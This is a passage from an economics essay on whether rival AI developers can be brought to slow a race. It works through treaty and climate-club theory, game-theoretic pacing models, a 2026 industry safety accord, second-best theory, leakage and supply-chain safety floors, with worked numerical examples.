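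Barrett also modelled countries that meet repeatedly and can punish each other, and reached almost the same result. A hundred countries can threaten to pollute freely if one of them cheats, but carrying out the threat would hurt all hundred, so the cheat has little reason to believe it. In later work, Barrett describes the choice negotiators then face between a demanding treaty with few members and a weak one with many.

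The prospects for an agreement are less bleak for AI than for the climate, as long as few parties can build the most advanced systems. If there are only two or three, even a treaty limited to three parties can include them all. Compliance would still be a problem, and more developers could reach the frontier later and find it profitable to stay outside.

### Climate clubs

William Nordhaus replied to this kind of pessimism in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of a climate club agree on a minimum domestic carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, which makes staying out costly. Members have a reason to carry out the penalty because a modest tariff can benefit the countries that impose it, whereas retaliating by polluting more harms them.

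Nordhaus simulated the idea with 15 regions. Without a tariff, no large group that made serious pollution cuts was stable. Most regions joined at a modest carbon price when there was a tariff of a few per cent. Participation was much harder to sustain at $100 a ton, the highest price in the simulations.

In the example with ten developers, a more ambitious target makes such a club more fragile because it increases the gain from leaving. If the other nine stick to an agreed speed of x, a developer gains (9 − x)²/2 by leaving, so the penalty must be at least that large. At the planner's speed of 4.5, it has to be about 10.1. At a speed of 7, a penalty of 2 is enough, and the developers still get 69 per cent of the possible gain. A club with a weak penalty therefore does better to set a target its members will keep to, even if that target falls short of the optimum.

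An AI club could deny outsiders advanced chips, cloud computing or access to its markets. The effect would depend on how much outsiders expected to gain by staying out. A tariff of a few per cent may sway a government that wants to save on its energy bill, but it would not deter a state that expected the first superintelligence to give it lasting dominance.

### The optimum as a yardstick and a meeting point

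A computed optimum can help negotiators see how far they are from it, even when nobody can enforce it. Climate economists have long used it this way. Nordhaus and Zili Yang (1996) ran one model of the world's regions under different assumptions about who decides. In the cooperative run, a planner chooses every region's emissions. In the non-cooperative run, each region chooses what is best for itself, given what the others do. Cooperation led to much larger emission cuts.

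Nordhaus and Yang also found that rich countries might be the main losers from cooperation. A cooperative run maximises a total, so it doesn't guarantee that everybody gains. Before basing a treaty on such a run, negotiators need to compare each party's payoff with what it would get without a treaty, and work out who would have to compensate whom.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has a collective target of holding global warming well below 2 degrees Celsius and trying to limit it to 1.5. Each country chooses its own contribution, and no one can penalise a country that does too little. The United Nations Environment Programme regularly compares the countries' pledges with the cuts the target requires. The target makes the shortfall visible, but it has not eliminated the shortfall or stopped the United States from leaving the agreement.

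The 2-degree target did not come from a planner's calculation. Countries negotiated around it for years while economists disagreed about whether it was right. In a 2018 lecture, Nordhaus put the optimal warming in 2100 at about 3.5 degrees. Martin Hänsel and colleagues (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, updated the climate science, damage estimates and discounting in Nordhaus's model and found that staying below 2 degrees could be optimal.

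A target also works as what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to. In the repeated game, if the two developers weigh the next period at 0.7, they can hold any common speed between 2 and 9, and the threat of a race doesn't determine which one they choose. A published optimum of 4 could give them a speed to settle on. For this purpose, whether the true optimum is 3.8 or 4.2 matters less than whether both developers recognise the number and can check that the other is keeping to it.

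### When rival AI firms could pace themselves

Some AI developers have asked for an agreement of this kind. In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement with 1,386 signatures urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. In September Amodei called for pacing the frontier. Critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

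Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that same month to find out when profit-maximising firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, each of two firms can set its speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race) and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk never falls as the leader moves further above it.

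Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Pacing means advancing at speed g, level with safety research. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the safe level would be worth as much to the firms as it actually is. The firms' behaviour depends on where this hazard lies relative to two cutoffs. The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the values in one of the paper's examples.

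| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing the case where both firms race with the case where both pace. Each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both race. If the hazard is below that amount, the firms prefer both racing to both pacing, so they have no reason to agree to pace.

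The upper cutoff concerns a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to the safe pace for a while, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard. If the hazard exceeds that growth, the leader does better by slowing down even though its rival never does, so racing forever can't be an equilibrium.

Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. In the example, where the hazard is 0.9, each firm gets 0.40 per unit of its current profit if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up gets 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing. A leader that expects a race therefore races, although both firms would prefer to pace together. A target with no authority behind it can do the most good in this range. The firms can sustain it with the same threat as the two developers, by pacing until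 one of them departs from the target and racing afterwards.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less speed by matching it. If the danger is constant above the safe level, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs. More patient firms are more willing to pace when the danger rises during a race, since they give more weight to the high risks that come later.

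A safe pace is harder to restore than to maintain. In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a leader only slightly above the safe level pauses and lets safety research catch up. If safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting and existing systems would remain dangerous during the pause. So a government that hopes firms will slow down by themselves should want them to do it early.

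The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. In the example, they would still race at a constant hazard of 0.4, which means a 33 per cent chance of disaster in each unit of time. For some parameter values, they can also sustain an arrangement in which they take turns developing at a dangerous speed, and both prefer this to pacing. A self-enforcing agreement between firms can therefore leave the public with more risk than a planner would accept.

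### Why danger matters here and not in Tan's model

Tan finds that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on whether players race, but this result depends on the assumption that holding back protects nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, holding back can protect both firms, so the size of the loss does matter. They note that pacing would be easier to support if firms counted society's losses as well as their own.

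In the model, the danger depends on the most capable system, so the leader sets the level of danger and lowers it at once by slowing down. The leader's rival can also see this and may respond by pacing once it catches up.

A firm that is behind is much closer to the position of Tan's players. Slowing down doesn't make it any safer while the leader determines the level of danger, and in the pacing equilibrium it races until it catches up. Tan's result is therefore a better guide to the incentives of a follower, or of a leader that is sure its rival will never stop. If a leader has a visible lead and its rival might match its restraint, it has a reason to slow down, and that reason gets stronger as the danger grows.

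### What rivals can't see

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model as a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A firm that secretly races through a lag of length L builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

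Pacing fails with any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive a lag of any length if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. In between, there is a longest lag beyond which pacing fails, provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. With a constant hazard and the same example values, the paper's formula gives a longest lag of about 0.09 units of time for a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 for a hazard of 0.9. The time units mean nothing outside the example, but the sevenfold difference shows that an agreement can tolerate much less secrecy when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

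Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to track what each company has developed. Compliance depends on rivals finding out quickly, so an evaluator that reported only to the company's own board would not shorten the lag.

### One lab slowing alone

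If labs cannot agree, one of them might still slow down by itself. Gan calculates the effect in the three-lab model, where a full race brings a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and a common rule a 6 per cent chance. If one lab cuts its capability research to the common rule's 0.06 per cent of computing power, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. This lowers the risk to 57 per cent, achieving 27 per cent of the common rule's reduction.

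Most of that reduction comes from the restrained lab's own research. If the rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, the risk would have fallen to about 61 per cent. The rivals' response accounts for the other 4 points, and Gan warns that this response could differ with other prizes. Near the racing equilibrium, rivals respond to slight restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than three times what a lab is worth without it, and by speeding up if it is less than that.

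Gan's payoff formula also shows how much the lab loses through restraint. The table gives approximate payoffs as multiples of a lab's value without the prize. In the last row, one lab breaks the common rule by raising its research to 5 per cent while the other two keep to it.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to the lab acting alone | Payoff to each other lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | – | 0.5 |
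| One slows to the common rule's pace | 57% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| All three follow the common rule | 6% | – | 1.6 |
| One breaks the common rule | 19% | 2.7 | 0.8 |

If one lab slows down alone, its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1 per cent and it loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles. All three labs would do far better under the common rule, but a lab that broke it would do even better. This is the same dilemma the two developers faced, and it leads Gan to conclude that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. The labs in this model choose their research share only once, so the conclusion leaves out the retaliation that Fudenberg and Koh's pacing depends on. A pledge has a better chance of holding if the labs can watch each other and change course in time.

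### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of its text. The accord makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and asks for four layers of controls and audits:

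- Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not break into technical systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
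- An independent committee of the board oversees the people running the controls and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to update safety standards as models become more capable. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but the companies commit to them either way.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

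Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. Each lab can still choose how much computing power to put into capability research, and gains as much as before by arriving early. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each lab would still set its own speed.

The audits could make development safer at a given speed, for example by leading labs to do more safety research. Gan tests this by raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power. The racing labs respond by increasing capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which leaves no computing power for customers, and the risk falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed would cut the risk to about 4 per cent. The fall of 21 percentage points without such a rule would still be well worth having, but the accord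 does not require a safety share anywhere near 25 per cent.

The accord looks like the kind of agreement that Barrett's work predicts, one that many American companies join because it requires little that would make them lose the race. The external auditor may be its most useful part for a later agreement on speed. An auditor who knew what each lab was developing internally could give rivals the early warning that Fudenberg and Koh find so important. But Gan points out that the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, and it sets no target for rivals to judge them against.

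Companies that wanted to go further would also have to consider competition law. A promise by rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel's agreement to restrict output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter labs from cooperating on safety, including by agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead proposes legislation or official guidance to clarify how labs may cooperate. Regulators have some reason for caution, since the labs' joint-profit optimum doesn't account for the interests of their customers or anyone else. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output.

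No Chinese company signed the accord, so even a strict speed limit among the signatories would leave their main foreign rivals free to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should pursue safety both on its own and in cooperation with others. If they are right about China, its participation might be easier to secure than the talk of a race suggests, because it would mostly be agreeing not to start racing. But Washington would have to make the offer, and the president rejected the idea of working with China in the same week as the accord (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

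## Testing whether a partial step helps or harms

Without an agreement that binds every developer, governments can take only partial steps. A partial step moves one actor or one choice towards its first-best value and leaves the others uncorrected. For example, the US government might slow American labs while foreign labs race, or tax the danger from AI without changing the prize for coming first. Whether such a step helps or harms depends largely on how it changes the uncorrected choices.

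### The second-best theorem

Lipsey and Lancaster (1956) proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for a first-best optimum, it is in general no longer best to meet the others.

Their proof starts with a planner who chooses the amounts x₁ to xₙ of n goods. Welfare is F(x₁, …, xₙ), and the equation G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describes what the economy can produce. Write Fᵢ for the welfare gained from a little more of good i, and Gᵢ for the resources it uses up. At the first-best optimum, every good meets the condition

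Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

The left side is the rate at which people would swap good n for good i, and the right side is the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. If people would give up two units of n for one more unit of i, and producers can make that unit by giving up only one unit of n, the economy should make more of i.

Now suppose the condition fails for good 1, perhaps because of a tax that nobody can repeal. Then F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1. The planner has to treat this as another constraint, so it looks for the best point of

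F − βG − μ(F₁/Fₙ − k × G₁/Gₙ)

The multipliers β and μ measure how much each constraint costs in welfare. Setting the slope with respect to each xᵢ to zero gives

Fᵢ − βGᵢ − μHᵢ = 0

where Hᵢ is the slope of the new constraint, or how much one more unit of good i changes the expression in brackets. Comparing good i with good n then gives

Fᵢ/Fₙ = (βGᵢ + μHᵢ)/(βGₙ + μHₙ)

Without the two μH terms, this would be the first-best condition. These terms appear because the amount of good i can affect the values of goods 1 and n and the cost of making them, and therefore how much harm the faulty condition does. They drop out only if μ is zero, which means the extra constraint does no harm, or if Hᵢ/Hₙ happens to equal Gᵢ/Gₙ.

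Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out that the theorem applies only to obstacles that break an optimality condition. A shortage of computer chips would change G, and therefore the best amounts, but the first-best conditions would keep their form. A rival that nobody can regulate does break a condition, because its speed stays wrong whatever the planner does elsewhere.

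Lipsey's *Generality Versus Context Specificity* gives a numerical example with three equally important goods, X, Y and Z. Y has a 10 per cent tax that the government can't remove, and X is untaxed. The first-best tax on Z is zero, but with the tax on Y in place, the best tax on Z is 4.8 per cent. The tax on Y makes people buy too little Y and too much X and Z, and a small tax on Z leads some of them to switch back to Y. If Z starts with any tax below 9.8 per cent, abolishing that tax lowers welfare.

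### What the theorem doesn't say

Lipsey and Lancaster claimed that removing one of several distortions may raise welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged, not that partial steps usually do harm. They added that an economy that meets more of the first-best conditions is not even likely to be better than one that meets fewer. Counting conditions is therefore a poor way to judge a reform, but this gives no reason to expect any particular reform to fail.

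The theorem is also about how far to change a policy, which is a separate question from whether to change it. If the tax on Z is 20 per cent, abolishing it overshoots the best rate of 4.8 per cent but still raises welfare.

The harm can be small too. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) uses a similar example to argue that following first-best rules piecemeal can be seriously harmful. When Y carries a 100 per cent tax, removing any tax on Z of up to 61 per cent lowers welfare. The range of harmful reforms is wide, but that doesn't show that any of them does much harm. In the example with three equally important goods, replacing the best tax on Z with no tax lowers welfare by the equivalent of about 0.02 per cent of consumption when the tax on Y is 10 per cent, and about 1 per cent when it is 100 per cent.

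In the two-developer example, a partial step does a lot of good. If developer 1 slows from 9 to 4 while developer 2 keeps racing at 9, the total rises from −9 to 3.5, even though developer 1 ends up worse off. That closes half the gap between the race and the optimum. The step works so well because developer 2 doesn't react to it and the harm from each developer's speed doesn't depend on the other's. If either assumption fails, a partial step could do harm overall.

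### Taxing a polluting monopolist

The standard example of a harmful partial step comes from the economist James Buchanan's 1969 paper *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure*. The government charges a polluting monopolist a Pigouvian tax, equal to the harm from one more unit.

With invented numbers, suppose the monopolist can charge a price of 10 − q if it makes q units. Each unit costs 2 to make and does 3 units of harm to the neighbours. Welfare is what the product is worth to buyers, minus the cost and the harm:

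10q − q²/2 − 2q − 3q = 5q − q²/2

Welfare is largest at 5 units, where it is 12.5. The monopolist maximises its profit, (8 − q)q, by making 4 units, so welfare is 12. With a tax of 3 per unit, its profit is (5 − q)q, and it makes only 2.5 units. The table compares the monopolist with a competitive industry that has the same costs and customers.

| | Output | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's optimum | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |
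| Monopolist without tax | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Monopolist with a tax of 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 9.375 |
| Competitive industry without tax | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Competitive industry with a tax of 3 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |

The same tax that brings the competitive industry to the optimum reduces welfare by more than a fifth under monopoly. Ignoring pollution makes a firm produce too much, and market power makes it produce too little. Under monopoly these two errors almost cancel out, and the tax corrects only the first. If the government can't change the monopoly, its best policy is to pay the polluter a subsidy of 2 per unit, which raises output to 5.

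Taxing a monopolist's pollution can still raise welfare. With the same demand and costs, the full tax would do so if each unit did more than about 5.3 units of harm, although a smaller tax would raise welfare more.

In an AI race, the externality and the contest effect push in the same direction, so correcting either one alone helps. But a tax on AI use could run into Buchanan's problem if one company dominates the market, because its high prices may already keep use below the best level.

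### The leakage test

When one developer slows down, others may speed up to take its customers, engineers or chips. This is called leakage, and it can make the slowdown harmful overall if the developers who speed up are more dangerous than the one that slowed down.

Suppose a careful developer does 2 units of harm for each unit of progress it makes, and a careless one does 10. The careful developer gives up one unit of progress, and the careless one responds by adding L units. The change in total harm is

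10L − 2

so restraint raises total harm if L is more than 0.2. In general, the threshold is the restrained developer's harm per unit divided by the harm per unit of whoever replaces it. If the careful developer withdraws a service from 100 customers, for instance, harm goes up once more than 20 of them move to the careless rival, even if the rest do without.

The threshold is much higher when a government restrains the careless developer. Each unit that developer cuts prevents 10 units of harm, so the restraint increases total harm only if the careful developer adds more than 5 units in response.

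Leakage also affects how far to go. Return to the two-developer example, and suppose that developer 2 now speeds up by half a unit for each unit that developer 1 slows down. (This response is an added assumption, since the original payoffs give developer 2 no reason to react.)

| Developer 1's speed | Developer 2's speed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | −9 |
| 7 | 10 | −6.5 |
| 4 | 11.5 | −12.1 |

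Slowing developer 1 to its first-best speed of 4 is now worse than leaving the race alone, but slowing it to 7 is better. At 7, slowing developer 1 by another unit would add 3 to the total, but developer 2 would speed up by half a unit in response, which would subtract 3, so slowing developer 1 further would gain nothing. The loss from developer 2's response corresponds to the μH terms in the theorem.

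A small first step helps in this example as long as leakage is below 1. Going all the way to 4 helps only if leakage is below about 0.41. A government therefore can't conclude that a large slowdown would be beneficial just because it has shown that a modest one is.

### What the test leaves out

The leakage test is a simple case of a method the economist Arnold Harberger described in 1971. To judge a small policy change, an analyst lists the activities it affects and keeps those where one more unit costs society more or less than it is worth. The analyst then multiplies each change in activity by that difference and adds up the results. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, reports that Harberger expected the list to be short enough to manage. But Lipsey thinks that nearly every activity belongs on it, and that anyone who claims only a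 few markets will react needs evidence for each case.

The test with 2 and 10 covers only two activities and counts only harm. Suppose each unit of the careful developer's progress also gives its customers 1 unit of benefit beyond what they pay, while the careless developer's progress gives none. Giving up a unit of the careful developer's progress then reduces net harm by only 1, so the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

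It also assumes that the harm per unit stays the same. If the careful developer publishes safety research that its rival uses, slowing it down could make the rival's work more dangerous. If the rival makes 10 units of progress and becomes slightly more careless, so that its harm rises from 10 to 10.2 per unit, it does 2 units of extra harm, which cancels the saving even with no leakage. But a careful developer that slows down to do more safety research might make its rival safer.

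Adding up harm unit by unit can be misleading when the harm is a catastrophe, because the danger may depend mostly on which developer is ahead. A careful leader could reduce the danger a great deal by slowing down while staying ahead, but if it falls behind, its careless rival will have the most capable system.

Leakage can also be negative. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, so its restraint does more good than its own reduction would alone.

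### Conditions for safe partial reform

Economists have looked for cases where a government can correct one distortion without studying all the others. Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston argued in 1965 that first-best rules still work in a part of an economy that is separable from the distorted part. Lipsey agrees that no second-best problem arises between two parts that don't affect each other at all, but he knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases.

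Two goods may not be separable even if having more of one doesn't change the value of the other. In Lipsey's 2012 example, welfare is the sum of three terms, one for each good, but the best tax on Z is still 4.6 per cent when Y has a 10 per cent tax, because the goods compete for the same resources. AI developers compete for chips, engineers and customers, so a government shouldn't assume that they are separable just because their accidents would be unrelated.

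Another approach is to shrink all the distortions in the same proportion, which keeps offsetting distortions in balance. In the example of Buchanan's monopolist, if the government charges half the pollution tax and also halves the mark-up from market power, output rises from 4 to about 4.3 and welfare from 12 to about 12.3. In the two-developer example, a common speed limit of 8 works similarly and stops either developer from speeding up in response.

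Lipsey says this generally holds for taxes. The objection is that real economies have many kinds of distortion, and it is hard to define an equal reduction in each. Nobody knows how to halve secrecy, market power and the risk of catastrophe together, let alone check that all three have fallen by half.

Governments can also start with the largest distortion. In Lipsey's example, a country taxes two imports and leaves its own product untaxed. Cutting the higher tax towards the lower one raises welfare if the goods are substitutes, because people switch from less distorted goods to the one they were buying far too little of. For the two AI developers, this means restraining the careless one first, because each unit of progress that moves to the careful developer cuts harm by 8.

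The rule can fail when activities go together. If Y and X are complements, so that people who buy more of one also buy more of the other, the best tax on Y is higher than the tax on Z, and cutting it to Z's rate would go too far. Something similar could happen with AI if independent safety researchers learned most of what they know by studying the careless developer's models. Shutting that developer down would also reduce safety research, which the world already has too little of.

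All these rules assume a fixed list of goods and known ways of making them. Lipsey objects that they ignore effects on innovation, even though a small change in the rate of progress can eventually outweigh everything in the original calculation. This is a serious weakness for AI policy, which is largely about the rate of progress.

### Ng's case for following the first-best rule

A government often won't know which way the other distortions have moved the best policy. Ng (2017, first published in 1977) argues in *Towards a Theory of Third-Best* that the government should then follow the first-best rule.

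The argument assumes that each further step away from the best policy does more damage than the one before. Suppose the first-best speed for a developer is 4, and the loss from going at the wrong speed is half the square of the error, as in the two-developer example. A distortion elsewhere has moved the best speed to either 3 or 5, and the regulator thinks both are equally likely. Staying at 4 loses 0.5 in either case. Moving to 5 loses nothing if the best speed is 5 and 2 if it is 3, for an average loss of 1, so the regulator does better on average by staying at 4.

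This has had some influence on policy. Lipsey notes that Australia's Productivity Commission argued in a 2008 report that pursuing the first best and ignoring other distortions would be "close to the mark".

But Lipsey objects that Ng's regulator starts at the first-best speed, but real regulators don't. Suppose the developer is going at 9 and the regulator doesn't know whether the best speed is 8 or 10. By Ng's reasoning, the regulator should keep the speed at 9, where the loss is 0.5. Moving to the first-best speed of 4 would raise the average loss to 13. Lipsey concludes that the argument supports whatever the status quo is.

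The disagreement is about what the regulator doesn't know. If it believes the best speed is 3 or 5 and the developer is going at 9, it should slow the developer to 4, which cuts the average loss from 13 to 0.5. If its uncertainty is centred on the current speed, it should do nothing. In *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agree that both theories are formally correct, but Lipsey still holds that Ng's main proposition applies only where the first-best rule is already in force, such as a pollution tax already set equal to the damage. In his reply, *Theory of Third Best*, Ng accepts the second-best theorem but maintains that useful piecemeal policies may still exist.

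A government considering a rule that binds every developer isn't really in either position, because it knows the race is too fast. Restraining only the careful developer is harder to judge. If the government has no idea whether leakage is above or below 0.2, it doesn't know whether slowing that developer would help, so Lipsey's advice to leave things alone seems better than Ng's until it finds out more.

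Lipsey also rejects Ng's assumption that damage keeps growing faster. A high enough tax on peanuts can stop people buying peanuts, but it can't drive a whole country's welfare to zero, so the curve must eventually flatten. In his numerical examples this happens only at tax rates of around 100 per cent, too high to matter much in practice. Flattening may matter more for AI, because once a catastrophe is very likely, extra speed can't make it much more likely. With the figures in Currie's single-planner model, the welfare curve starts to flatten at 140 units of AI use, and Ng's assumption stops holding there. Currie's close race ends at 139 units.

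### What Lipsey made of the theorem

Fifty years after the original article, Lipsey advised giving up on general rules and working on specific problems. Governments can't list all the distortions in an economy, so they can't calculate its second-best optimum, and they can't reach the first-best one either. They can still find the cheapest way to cut a pollutant by a given amount, or decide where a bridge would relieve the most traffic. Economists can answer such questions using theory, evidence and judgement, and later check their answers against results. An equivalent question in AI policy would be how to stop the theft of dangerous models at the lowest cost, while looking for side effects such as leakage.

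Lipsey sees a deeper problem when technology is changing. Firms looking for the next breakthrough don't know the odds of success, and equally well-informed firms often try different things. Lipsey argues that under these conditions nobody can define the efficient allocation of resources until the results are known. If he is right, this counts against any computed optimum for AI development, however the government means to use it. It counts less against the claim that developers are going too fast, because that claim may hold across a wide range of assumptions about the odds.

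Critics complain that second-best theory can justify almost any intervention, since an advocate can always find some other distortion that the policy might offset. Lipsey replies that markets are the best known way of allocating resources, so anyone who wants to override them needs a well-reasoned case. That standard rules out massive permanent tariffs but allows a new industry carefully designed protection that ends on a set date.

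A government that wanted to limit its own careful developers' progress could also set an end date for the limit and measure leakage while it is in force. If the careful developers gave up 10 units of progress and careless rivals added 1 more than they otherwise would have, harm would have fallen by 10, and the government could renew the limit. If the rivals added 3, harm would have risen by 10, and the limit should lapse. Estimating what the rivals would have done anyway would be hard, and ending the limit would not reverse any lead they had gained.

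## Partial steps in models of AI development

The leakage test checks whether a partial step moves activity from a restrained developer to an unrestrained one. Economists who model AI development have found other ways a partial step can go wrong. A rule for one firm can lead its supplier to spend less on safety, and a measure that makes AI safer can encourage labs to go faster. Some of these steps make AI more dangerous, while others only achieve less than a regulator would hope.

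### A safety floor for one firm in the chain

For many AI products, one firm creates a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level that only the second firm has to meet.

In the simplest version of their model, the creator adds some safety, the adapter then adds more, and a safer product earns more revenue. Suppose revenue is 2 per unit of safety, the firms split it equally, and each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Each firm's profit is then

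(safety of the finished product) − (safety the firm adds)²

Each unit of safety earns each firm 1, and adding another unit costs a firm more the more it has already added. Each firm stops at 0.5, so the product's safety is 1 and each firm makes 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Both stop too early because each pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only half the revenue from it. If each added 1, safety would be 2 and each firm would make 2 − 1 = 1.

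Now the regulator requires the adapter to deliver a safety of at least 0.9. The product is already at 1, but the creator can now add nothing and leave the adapter to reach 0.9 alone. The adapter will comply, because doing so earns it 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 and quitting earns it nothing. The creator then gets 0.9 instead of 0.75, and the product's safety falls to 0.9. The adapter adds 0.4 more than before and the creator 0.5 less, so this is like leakage of 1.25.

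| Minimum safety | Creator adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Adapter 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Adapter 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Creator 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Creator 0.6, adapter 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Creator 1, adapter 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

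A safety floor below 0.75 on the adapter changes nothing, because the creator prefers to keep investing. A floor between 0.75 and 1 lowers safety to the level of the floor. A floor above 1 raises safety, but the creator adds only enough to keep the adapter from quitting, and takes all the profit.

Safety floors on both firms can help everyone, because each firm's extra safety work earns revenue for the other. The firms could try to agree on the same levels without a regulator, but the adapter moves last, and once the creator had added 0.6, the adapter would make more by adding 0.5 than the promised 0.6. A floor makes the promise binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

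They prove that for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some floor just below the unregulated level lowers safety. The larger the creator's share, the wider the range of harmful floors. If the creator got a fifth of the revenue in this example, only floors between 0.9 and 1 would lower safety. They also simulate firms that choose performance as well as safety. With three adapters, a floor of 1.2 on the adapters alone makes two of the three products less safe, and adding a floor of 0.8 on the creator prevents this.

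The result assumes that the adapter can make up for whatever the creator leaves out. That may be realistic for a chatbot that gives poor medical advice. It is less realistic for a model with dangerous knowledge built in, which an adapter might be unable to make safe however much it spent. The economic model also counts only the two firms' profits, so even a safety level of 2 could be too low for the public.

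### Limiting the resources of a race

Proposals to slow AI often involve restricting computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that this can make AGI more dangerous when few firms are competing. In its model, each firm divides a fixed budget between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. If the budget is cut, firms still compete for the prize of coming first and still disregard the harm they do to others, and they may divide what they have left differently.

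A larger budget makes AGI safer when there are few enough firms that each can expect to gain on average when somebody achieves AGI. Above that number, the expected payoff from AGI is negative but firms race anyway, and a larger budget makes AGI more dangerous. The cut-off depends on the payoffs, so it can differ from race to race.

A simpler race with invented numbers shows why the sign of the payoff matters. Each firm spends a share x of its budget on speed, and its chance of finishing in any period is proportional to that spending. If it finishes, there is a catastrophe with probability x. The winner gets a prize of 1 if all goes well, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. A firm that finishes therefore expects (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x. By finishing it gives up U, which is what it could expect from letting the race continue. It chooses x to make x(1 − 2x − U) as large as possible, which gives

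x = (1 − U)/4

A firm hurries less when its expected payoff from the race, U, is higher. With two firms, U is positive, and larger budgets raise it by bringing the expected gain closer, so each firm hurries less. With six firms, each has a small chance of winning the prize and a large chance of suffering a catastrophe caused by another firm, so U is negative. Larger budgets then lower U by bringing the expected loss closer, and each firm hurries more in the hope of winning.

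| Number of firms | Chance that AGI is catastrophic, small budgets | Chance that AGI is catastrophic, budgets ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 27% | 29% |

(With a small budget, a firm that spent everything on speed would finish at a rate equal to the discount rate.)

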